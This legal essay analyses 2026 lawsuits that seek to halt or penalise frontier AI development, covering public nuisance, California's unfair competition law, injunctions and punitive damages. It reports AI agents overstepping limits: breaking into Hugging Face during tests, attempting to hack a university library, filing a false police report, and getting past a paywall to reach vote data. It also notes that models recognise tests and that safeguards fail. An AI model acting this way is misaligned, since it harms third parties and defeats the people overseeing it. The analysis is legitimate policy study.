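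A lawsuit over future harm from misaligned AI would be unlikely to succeed in an American federal court. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals accepted that climate change was injuring a group of young people and that federal policy had contributed. But it dismissed their case because designing and supervising a national plan to cut emissions was beyond a judge's power. Asking a court to order a national plan for AI safety would raise the same objection, and the plaintiffs would have less evidence of present injury.

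A European association would have a better chance of being heard, but its case would be harder than that of the Swiss women, who could rely on decades of measurements, an international scientific consensus and targets that Switzerland had accepted and then missed. The Court also tied its rule on associations to the special features of climate change, so it might not extend the rule to AI. Even a victory would achieve much less than a halt. The Court left Switzerland to choose its own climate measures, and a European government that lost a similar case over AI would have little control over models trained in California.

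## Asking a court to halt development: public nuisance and unfair competition

Between June and November 2026, Florida, eight other states and four nonprofits asked state courts to restrict how AI companies develop new models. They rely mainly on consumer-protection statutes and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a court stop an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. The plaintiffs have fairly good evidence that chatbots have harmed users and that agents have broken into computers, but the most ambitious orders they want concern models that nobody has built yet.

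### What the plaintiffs allege and what they want

Florida's case began as a broad consumer suit. In a June 1 complaint, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, on ten counts. Four rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The harms it alleges are nearly all past ones, including advice to mass shooters, encouragement of suicide, addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers, and the collection of young children's data without their parents' consent.

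Loss of control plays a small part in Florida's complaint. In one paragraph of the defective design count, the state argues that ChatGPT's dangers, including, according to the defendants, human extinction, outweigh its benefits. The next paragraph turns to dangers that arise "more immediately", and the nuisance count doesn't mention extinction. The allegation closest to alignment is that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A court could decide whether that promise misled consumers without deciding whether AI will turn against people.

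In June, Florida asked a court to rule that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance. It also sought damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, a permanent ban on the unfair practices, limits on collecting data from children under 13, and an end to misleading statements about risk. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from training any models.

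Florida went much further on September 28, when it asked for a temporary injunction to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. The case is in state court, after a federal court sent it back. A temporary injunction protects the rights at stake in a lawsuit until trial. Florida's June complaint, which predates the Hugging Face breach, is about harm to ChatGPT users. Unless Florida has since widened its claims, it has to explain how that harm justifies controls on training unreleased models.

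The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 have a similar problem. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others, and they want financial penalties for this present harm. They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values". No court is known to have granted that order.

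The nonprofits' case centres on loss of control. Irreplaceable Education Fund, joined by Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco on November 12. The complaint names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. Besides the Hugging Face breach, the plaintiffs cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They use these incidents mainly as evidence of what more capable systems would do. They argue that the companies are close to building AI that improves itself without human help and have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm.

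The plaintiffs identify five unlawful practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human work
- building artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks) or anything beyond it
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
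- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer may be unable to contain

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs ask the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. The halt would last long enough for safety measures to catch up, according to Head Topics' news digest *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. On November 13, Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case and no response from any defendant.

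### Public nuisance and a system nobody has built

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have helped cause it. The nonprofits follow this wording closely, accusing the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

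A public right belongs to people collectively, like the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Many individual injuries don't add up to a violation of a public right, even if the same product caused them all. This is a problem for Florida, because a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself wrongs that teenager and his family. If ChatGPT does this to a thousand teenagers, a defendant can still argue that these are a thousand private wrongs. An AI system that disabled the power grid or the internet would interfere with something everyone uses. The catastrophic claims therefore fit the definition of a public right better than the chatbot claims do, although the evidence for the catastrophic claims is much weaker.

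Courts also disagree about whether makers of ordinary products can create a public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier. A California appeal court upheld the companies' liability. It treated housing as a community resource, comparable to water or electricity, so lead paint inside private homes could violate a public right. The companies were liable because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while they actually knew that it was dangerous to children; making or selling it would not have been enough. The court reduced the $1.15 billion judgment because there was too little evidence that the companies' promotions had led anyone to use lead paint in houses built after 1950.

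Oklahoma's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The court reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer doesn't control its product after the sale, and that nuisance law could make the manufacturer liable forever. It added that such policy questions belong to the legislature.

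The Oklahoma court's point about control is less persuasive for AI. A drug company can't recall a pill that a patient has swallowed, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls or rents, and can change or withdraw the model. In the July breach, the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and nobody had bought them. The court's point is stronger for models that anyone can download, such as some of Meta's, because the developer loses control once people have copies.

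*ConAgra* helps the nonprofits more than it helps Florida, whose own case law is closer to Oklahoma's. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for public nuisance and asked the court to order them to redesign their products. A Florida appeal court rejected the claim, holding that the makers didn't control the criminals who misused their guns. It also saw the suit as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI can make the same objection to an order about how it trains its models, though Florida can answer that a state attorney general has statutory powers to stop nuisances.

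Whether an interference is unreasonable depends on how serious the harm is and how useful the conduct is. A judge applying this test to ChatGPT would have complaints, usage data and medical evidence. For a future model, the judge would have to guess at the harm, its probability, and the value of any medicines or discoveries the model might produce. No ordinary benefit could outweigh a realistic chance of extinction, so the dispute would be about how likely extinction is.

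Causation poses a similar problem. A plaintiff in California has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. This is not hard to show for the July breach, because OpenAI ran the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. For a model that OpenAI might train next spring, the plaintiff has to predict its training method, safeguards and tasks, and how everyone who might intervene would respond.

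Courts can stop a nuisance before it begins, but they require stronger evidence than for an existing one, usually that the harm is highly probable or practically certain. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), the owners of buildings near an airport's jet-fuel tanks brought a private nuisance claim because they feared an explosion. A California appeal court rejected the claim because it rested only on fear of a future injury. A claim based on fear of a superintelligence would probably be weaker, since jet fuel is at least known to be explosive.

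*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) helps the plaintiffs more. A company had opened a toxic waste site above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with permits from state regulators. The state's Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste because it found serious injury highly probable. In a separate opinion, Justice Ryan argued that a smaller chance of harm should be enough if the harm would be very severe.

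A court that followed Justice Ryan's reasoning would also need to set a minimum probability of harm, which his opinion doesn't supply. Suppose a judge would stop an activity that had a 50% chance of killing 100 people, which makes 50 expected deaths. If she applied the same figure everywhere, she would also have to stop an activity with a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000 people, and one with a 1 in 160 million chance of killing all eight billion. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and many kinds of research might fail the test.

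The waste in Wilsonville was already in the ground, and experts could test the soil and the mine. The closest equivalent in AI is a finished model that its developer keeps for internal use, because evaluators can study it. Under nuisance law, a court could justify an order against such a model much more easily than one against every more capable model that five companies might ever build.

### What California treats as unlawful or unfair

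The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) might avoid some of these difficulties. It covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one. A court can issue an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so the statute clearly allows action before the harm occurs. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under it. According to Head Topics, the nonprofits claim standing on the ground that they had to divert resources from other planned work.

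The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff treat a business's violation of almost any statute or common-law rule as unfair competition, often even if the original statute gives private people no right to sue. The nonprofits appear to use public nuisance as the underlying violation. That might help them avoid the usual rule that a private person who sues over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. They would still have to prove the nuisance.

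The approach is plausible. In *Sierra Club v. Exxon Mobil*, environmental nonprofits combined public nuisance with the UCL, alleging that Exxon had promoted single-use plastic by suggesting that it was disposable when it was not. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025). But that case concerned plastic and pollution that already existed.

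Of the five practices the nonprofits cite, the claim about hacking has the clearest basis in existing law. California's computer-crime statute prohibits knowingly accessing computer systems without permission. The word "knowingly" is still a problem, because OpenAI didn't notice the July attack until days after it ended. The companies have a weaker excuse now, because they continue to run agents that they know sometimes break into other people's systems. But knowing that a break-in may happen is closer to recklessness than to the knowledge the statute requires.

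No California statute prohibits developing artificial general intelligence or using AI to improve AI. To challenge those two practices, the plaintiffs must rely on either public nuisance or the ban on "unfair" practices in the state's unfair competition law. California's appeal courts use several tests of unfairness in consumer cases, and the state's Supreme Court has not chosen between them. Under one test, courts weigh the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the practice. Under another, a practice is unfair if it violates a public policy tied to a specific law. Under a third, taken from federal consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

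The weighing test is the best one for the nonprofits because it lets a judge consider the size of a possible catastrophe. Under the public-policy test, they would probably rely on SB 53, in which the Legislature recognised loss of control as a danger. But the duties in SB 53 assume that developers will go on building models, so the companies have a good argument that the state's policy is to manage the risk, not to stop development.

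The companies might also claim that SB 53 protects them. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the UCL to attack conduct that the Legislature has clearly permitted, but it also said that failing to prohibit something is not the same as permitting it. SB 53 regulates frontier training without expressly authorising it and leaves other legal duties in place, so this defence looks weak.

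Another California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability just by saying that its agents chose on their own to attack Hugging Face. It can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or blame someone else's carelessness.

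AB 316 is of limited use to a plaintiff seeking a halt to development. It applies where AI has allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff", and the 2026 intrusions mostly harmed others. It may not apply to future harm at all. It also doesn't attribute a model's apparent knowledge to the company, so it wouldn't fill the gap in the computer-crime claim. It is mainly useful in a suit by a victim, such as Hugging Face.

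In a press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the nonprofits' suit, calls it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows to be unsafe in any respect. This can't be right as a general rule, because the makers of cars, kitchen knives and chemotherapy drugs all know their products are unsafe in some respects. Legality normally depends on whether a product is more dangerous than its benefits justify, or whether the seller hid the danger.

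### What the executives' warnings prove

All the plaintiffs want to use the companies' own words. The nonprofits quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", Mark Zuckerberg's concern about keeping control of superintelligence, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite the Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. The nonprofits and Florida both quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but there will be great companies in the meantime.

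Courts usually exclude statements made outside court as hearsay, but a party's own statements are an exception. A judge could therefore let the nonprofits use Amodei's estimate against Anthropic. It wouldn't automatically be evidence against Google or Meta, which never adopted it. Altman's remark is harder to use against OpenAI. An article that Florida cites for it is from June 2015, and OpenAI didn't announce its existence until that December, so he wasn't speaking for the company. Florida can use the remark against Altman because it sued him personally, which the nonprofits did not do.

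The statements are most useful as proof of knowledge. In *ConAgra*, the cities had to prove that the paint companies actually knew of the danger, and they had to assemble the evidence from old trade documents and medical reports. A plaintiff suing an AI company can quote its chief executive. The statements also make it hard for a company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The statements are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. A judge would want to know how Amodei arrived at 25% and what it covers. California judges must exclude speculative expert opinion, and an executive's rough number would have trouble passing that test if a plaintiff offered it as an expert estimate. Many of the statements also concern AI in general and were made years before the defendants built their present systems, such as Musk's 2014 remark about the demon.

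Using these warnings against the people who gave them is somewhat unfair. A company that assessed its risks honestly could end up in a worse legal position than one that said nothing, and other companies might learn to keep quiet. For a similar reason, courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident. But no equivalent rule covers warnings made before an accident, and the plaintiffs can reasonably argue that someone who believes a product might kill everyone shouldn't gain an advantage from having said so in public.

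Hetzscholdt's November analysis, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), finds the nonprofits' evidence of systems getting around safety controls credible but their claims about existential threats speculative. He thinks the suit strengthens the case for independent audits, whatever its outcome. That seems about right. The incident records show that current safeguards fail, and the executives' statements show that the companies were worried, but a judge could not use either to calculate the chance of a disaster from the next training run.

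### The test for an injunction before trial

A case like this could take years to reach trial, and by then the models in dispute might be several generations old. A plaintiff who wants to affect those models while they are current needs a preliminary injunction, which Florida courts call a temporary injunction. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order serves the public interest.

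The U.S. Supreme Court made the harm requirement stricter in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because it might injure whales. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. It also found that even likely harm to the whales would not outweigh the public interest in a well-trained navy. Under *Winter*, a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction would probably not be "likely" harm, although almost anyone would find it intolerable.

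*Winter* doesn't bind state courts, where all these suits are. Florida's test has similar elements, including a substantial likelihood of success. Florida's appeal courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks to enforce its own laws, which would help the attorney general considerably. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a very strong showing on harm can partly make up for a weaker one on the merits. This approach is the most favourable to a plaintiff who fears a small chance of an enormous disaster, but that plaintiff still needs a reasonable chance of winning.

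Catastrophe easily meets one half of the irreparable-harm requirement, since no payment could make up for mass death. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on November 10, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. After that warning, the company would struggle to argue that victims could collect damages afterwards.

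The plaintiffs have the most trouble with the other half, likelihood. At this stage, only harm that would occur before trial counts. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1% and the trial were two years away, the relevant chance would be about 2%. Amodei's prediction of a rogue botnet helps the plaintiffs because the period he gave could end before a trial. But he said only that it could happen, and *Winter* shows that a federal judge would give little weight to a mere possibility.

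Smaller harms are much easier to prove. After the incidents of 2026, a judge could well find it likely that another agent will break into someone's computer before trial. That finding would support an order limited to that danger, such as one requiring companies to keep agents under test off the live internet, monitor their communications and notify victims quickly. It would not support a ban on new models, because an injunction should go no further than the violation requires.

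The balance of hardships also favours a narrow order. Cutting tests off from the internet costs a developer relatively little, and OpenAI says it has already done so. A freeze could cost the five companies enormous sums, delay useful products and help competitors whom the order doesn't cover. A California court that grants a preliminary injunction also normally has to require private plaintiffs to provide security, which pays the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits couldn't plausibly guarantee the losses of Google and Meta. The attorneys general wouldn't have to provide security, because governments are exempt.

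Voluntary pauses complicate the balance further. After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. Anthropic has delayed its next generation until January 2027. A company can cite a pause as evidence that a court order is unnecessary. In California, a judge can refuse an injunction if the defendant has stopped in good faith and isn't likely to start again. But both companies plan to start again, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite its pause. Florida can also argue that if OpenAI could stop voluntarily, an order to stop would not cause it great hardship.

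The companies also complain that they face lawsuits for slowing down too. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, users in Florida and California responded with an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". This is an argument for a court order or a statute, because a company that obeys a judge is much safer under antitrust law than one that makes a deal with its rivals.

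### Whether a company could obey the order

Someone who breaks an injunction can be fined or jailed for contempt, so the court has to specify clearly what the injunction forbids. Florida's rules of procedure require reasonable detail, and federal and California courts have similar requirements. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data-security programme. The order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing, so no court could tell whether the laboratory had complied.

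The eight states' wording is vaguer than that. People disagree about abortion, religion and taxes, so "human values" doesn't identify one set of aims for a model to follow. Even if everyone agreed, no accepted test could show that a model holds those values, especially since models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The order would also require OpenAI to "ensure" alignment, which nobody can currently do. It would therefore be a complete ban on self-improving models, worded as a condition. If the states want a ban, it would be more honest to ask for one, and a judge would then weigh the harm it would do.

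"Self-improving" needs a definition as well. Developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and grade other models, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes recursive self-improvement. The nonprofits' version, which targets AI that autonomously conducts or directs research, is somewhat clearer. A court could make it workable by requiring a named employee to approve each experiment, although the employee might approve everything without reading it.

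The plaintiffs want to ban "more capable" systems, but capability is hard to measure. A new model might be better than the last at mathematics but no better at hacking. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easy to check, but companies could still improve their models through better methods. The end date is also uncertain, since the plaintiffs want the freeze to last until safety measures catch up, and someone would have to decide when that had happened.

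Florida's request is the easiest to turn into an order. "Outside oversight" is vague, but a judge could name an evaluator, list what it may see, and forbid training above a certain scale until the evaluator has filed a report. Courts often appoint monitors for companies and public bodies. OpenAI has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so it would have trouble claiming the arrangement is impossible. Such an order would still leave open the level of risk at which the evaluator should refuse approval.

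If a court has authority over a company, its injunction binds the company itself, so a California judge could in principle order Anthropic not to train a model in a data centre in another state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which makes its courts the natural place for such a case. Florida is in a weaker position because its complaint is about ChatGPT as used in Florida, and OpenAI can object, including on constitutional grounds, that a Highlands County judge should not supervise research in San Francisco.

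Different courts could also issue OpenAI different orders. If one of the eight states won its order and the other seven lost, OpenAI could hardly train a separate model for that one state, so the strictest order would in effect apply nationwide. No American judge could bind a developer in China that isn't a party to the case.

### Whether judges should decide this at all

The companies' formal answers to the newest suits aren't available yet, but OpenAI will probably argue, as it did against Tamlyn Hunt, that nuisance law doesn't cover potential harm from a lawful product and that judges shouldn't set such policy. In its public reply to Florida, OpenAI made the related point that safety standards should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

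Under California law, the companies can make this argument more precisely. Judges can decline to apply the UCL when a case would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital operator challenged the way a health insurer had passed financial risk to a middleman. The appeal court refused to intervene because it would have had to decide how much risk such contracts should be allowed to shift across the health-care market. Deciding how capable AI should become and how much safety research is enough would be even harder.

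Legislators, unlike a judge, can also hold hearings, hire technical staff, cover every company at once, pay for inspectors and change the rules when the technology changes. A San Francisco judge would have to rely on the witnesses the two sides call. California's elected officials have already considered stronger measures. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, and a year later signed the milder SB 53. A court that froze development would give the plaintiffs far more than they could get from the political process.

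The nonprofits reply that they want the court to apply existing law, as Robert Weissman of Public Citizen says in the press release. California's Unfair Competition Law is deliberately broad because legislators can't predict every harmful business practice, and the state's courts have long read it that way. Judges have also closed polluting plants and waste dumps without waiting for a special statute. The plaintiffs ask why AI companies should be the only ones allowed to treat their unsafe products as "inevitable".

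They also argue that leaving the problem to legislators instead of the courts might be too slow if the danger is as close as some of the companies' own leaders believe. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation, partly from fear of losing ground to China, and Congress hasn't passed any. This argument became a little weaker in November, when Democrats who had stressed the need to regulate AI won control of Congress. That gives a reluctant judge a reason to wait and see what Congress does.

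The reply about existing law works well for orders that resemble what courts already do, such as making a company secure its tests or stop misleading parents, but less well for a general freeze. The judges in *Wilsonville* dealt with one site, known chemicals and a danger that engineers could describe. A freeze on frontier AI would cover a whole field of research, and the judge would have to keep reassessing, possibly for years, whether the field was safe enough to restart.

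## Liability for damages when the worst harm could never be compensated

A suit for damages avoids much of the guesswork in a suit to halt development, because the injury has already happened. The victim has standing, the court has a real loss to measure, and no judge has to supervise a company's research. Such a suit works fairly well for a misaligned model that does limited harm, but no court could collect full compensation for a harm that killed everyone or far exceeded the developer's assets.

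### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a user who tells a model to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The account holders could sue the developer for negligence, for selling a defective product, or for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity.

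Negligence is the safest legal theory because it already applies to nearly every risky activity. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of injury it could have foreseen. American courts often judge reasonable care by a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If $5 million of monitoring would have removed a 10% chance of $200 million in thefts, the developer should have paid for it, because the expected loss was $20 million. Courts also treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, so negligence would be easier to prove against a large developer that ignored the framework it published under SB 53.

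The intrusions of 2026 and the developers' own warnings should make foreseeability fairly easy to prove. Causation can be harder to prove, because someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

A negligence claim can also fail because of the type of loss. Negligence law covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Stolen money might count as purely financial harm, and so might the two weeks Hugging Face's security team spent on the July breach.

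Product liability would spare the plaintiff some of these problems. In many states the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. One test of a defect is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and consumers don't expect an assistant to rob a bank. But American courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead, and the parties settled before trial. Product liability also generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it probably wouldn't cover the July breach, which happened while OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests.

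The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. If an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the producer proves otherwise. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

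Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers activities such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. The plaintiff has to prove that the activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Judges consider how serious the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits the community. Frontier AI development fits several of these factors, because only a handful of companies do it, the harm could be enormous, and no amount of care currently guarantees an aligned model. But its benefits count against strict liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities. Courts also rarely apply the rule to an object that has left its maker's control, though this matters less for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

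### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars want to replace negligence with a stricter liability rule for AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), partly because it covers cases that other rules miss. Even if a model has no defect, its developer can be negligent in how it uses the model internally, guards the weights against theft, or releases them to the public, or in giving a dangerous model to the wrong customer.

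He also thinks strict liability could suppress useful models, because a developer would pay for the harm its models do to outsiders but collect only some of the benefits. For example, a hypothetical model might bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer earns $1 billion, and do $2 billion of harm that reasonable care couldn't prevent. Society would gain $8 billion on balance, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence it would release the model, and the victims would bear the $2 billion themselves. Whether that is acceptable depends a lot on who the victims are and whether they share in the benefits.

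Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. To fill the gap for financial and emotional harm, he would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that act in ways forbidden to people. The ALI Adviser, a legal website that carries his summary, lists theft, deceit and outrage as examples. The bank customers could then sue over their stolen money. But courts would face the same awkward question about a model's state of mind as under SB 53.

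Ramakrishnan's other proposed change is a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of really bad behaviour could usually find enough evidence anyway, but the cost of finding it discourages some people from suing and makes others settle for less.

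The doctrine resembles an old rule that lets courts infer negligence from accidents that don't normally happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Models sometimes misbehave even at careful companies, so a malfunction is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. This is a good reason to prefer the milder version of the doctrine. Neither version helps much when the misbehaviour is subtle, such as confident false answers that nobody catches.

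Ramakrishnan thinks tort law also penalizes developers for investigating risks, and that no change in doctrine can fix this. A developer that tests its model for deception and records the results creates evidence for a future plaintiff, while one that never tests has less to hand over. Because society relies heavily on these companies to discover the risks, he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

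The specialists Romanosky and colleagues questioned for RAND preferred disclosure incentives to mandatory audits. They agree with Ramakrishnan about the value of information but are more pessimistic about regulation, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years. The study suggests legal safe harbours for researchers, which would reduce the legal risk of looking for problems. The two views are compatible, since Ramakrishnan argues for what is needed and the panel was also judging what is feasible. Illinois has since passed an audit law, so the panel may have been too pessimistic, at least about the states.

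### Why ordinary damages deter too little

Damages normally compensate victims for the harm they suffer. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost. But a company can't pay more than it has. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If a company with that much money took a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but its expected payment would be at most $1.31 billion. It would have little financial reason to spend $5 billion on preventing the accident, even though the precaution would be worth 20 times its price.

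A company can expect to pay no damages for causing human extinction. Negligence law could still treat the company as careless for skipping a cheap precaution, but nobody would be left to enforce the judgment. The company's staff would also die, which gives them a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss.

AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* is a 2024 interview with a law professor at Touro University who has tried to solve the problem of liability for harms that could never be compensated. Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include extinction, disasters that would stop the courts from working, and losses too large for any company or insurer to pay. A million deaths would be too large a loss, because at $10 million each the damages would be $10 trillion.

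### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts already award punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's loss, to punish very bad conduct. He would also use them to make a developer pay for the much worse harm that its decision to train or release a model might have caused.

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

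*Punitive award = expected uncompensable harm ÷ probability of a compensable incident*

The division is necessary because the developer pays only if an incident occurs that someone can sue over. If that happens half the time, each award has to be twice the expected harm for the developer's average payment to equal it.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a smaller incident. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion. One millionth of that is $80 billion, and dividing by 0.5, the chance of the smaller incident, gives an award of $160 billion. American regulators use a value close to $10 million per life. Weil says tort judgments tend to use a lower figure because they leave out what a person's life was worth to that person. The calculation leaves out everyone who might have been born later.

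Under this rule, the developer would prefer to delay releasing a model if waiting removed the risk and cost less than $80 billion. That would be a powerful incentive, since even six weeks without any sales would have cost Anthropic about $8 billion, a tenth of that, based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion reported by thezvi. Weil gives a similar example, in which a company delays a risky model for six months until better tools for inspecting it are available. For him, the main advantage is that the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe, because the companies, which have most of the expertise, would have the incentive to find out.

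The award depends enormously on the probability of extinction:

| Invented chance of extinction | Expected harm | Award if a smaller incident has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $160 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $1.6 quadrillion |

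The lowest of these awards is an ordinary business expense for a frontier developer, while the highest is more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. The risk of extinction also contributes far more to expected harm than the risk of lesser disasters. In the interview, Weil combines a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and the second risk would add only $1 billion to the expected harm.

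Weil would apply such an award to only some AI accidents, and would make it larger where a precaution against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is a good candidate, unlike a chatbot that libels someone, because better containment helps against both harms.

This condition matters because a developer could otherwise reduce the number of embarrassing incidents without making its models safer. Suppose it installed a filter that cut the chance of a small incident from 50% to 5% but did not change the chance of extinction. If the award stayed at $160 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $80 billion to $8 billion. A court could restore the incentive by recalculating the award with the new probability, but that would raise it to $1.6 trillion.

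### Whether the award would work in practice

Juries would have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on. Weil replies that they would decide how much risk the developer should have seen in this particular system when it chose to train or release it, which is a narrower question than whether AI will destroy the world. The way the system failed would be evidence, and each side would call experts, as they do now when juries set damages for pain and suffering. His proposal doesn't require every jury to be right, as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because a developer planning ahead responds to the average award.

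That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the true risk is one in a million and nine juries out of ten estimate it correctly, but the tenth puts it at one in 10,000. The average award is then about $1.7 trillion, 11 times the correct amount. A jury that estimates too low can't offset this, because an award can't fall below zero. Juries would therefore have to be accurate in their rare, very high estimates as well as their typical ones, and no current evidence suggests that they could be.

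The U.S. Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million in a case where compensation was $1 million, and said few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. If a rogue agent did $10 million of damage, a nine-to-one limit would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a thousandth of Weil's $160 billion.

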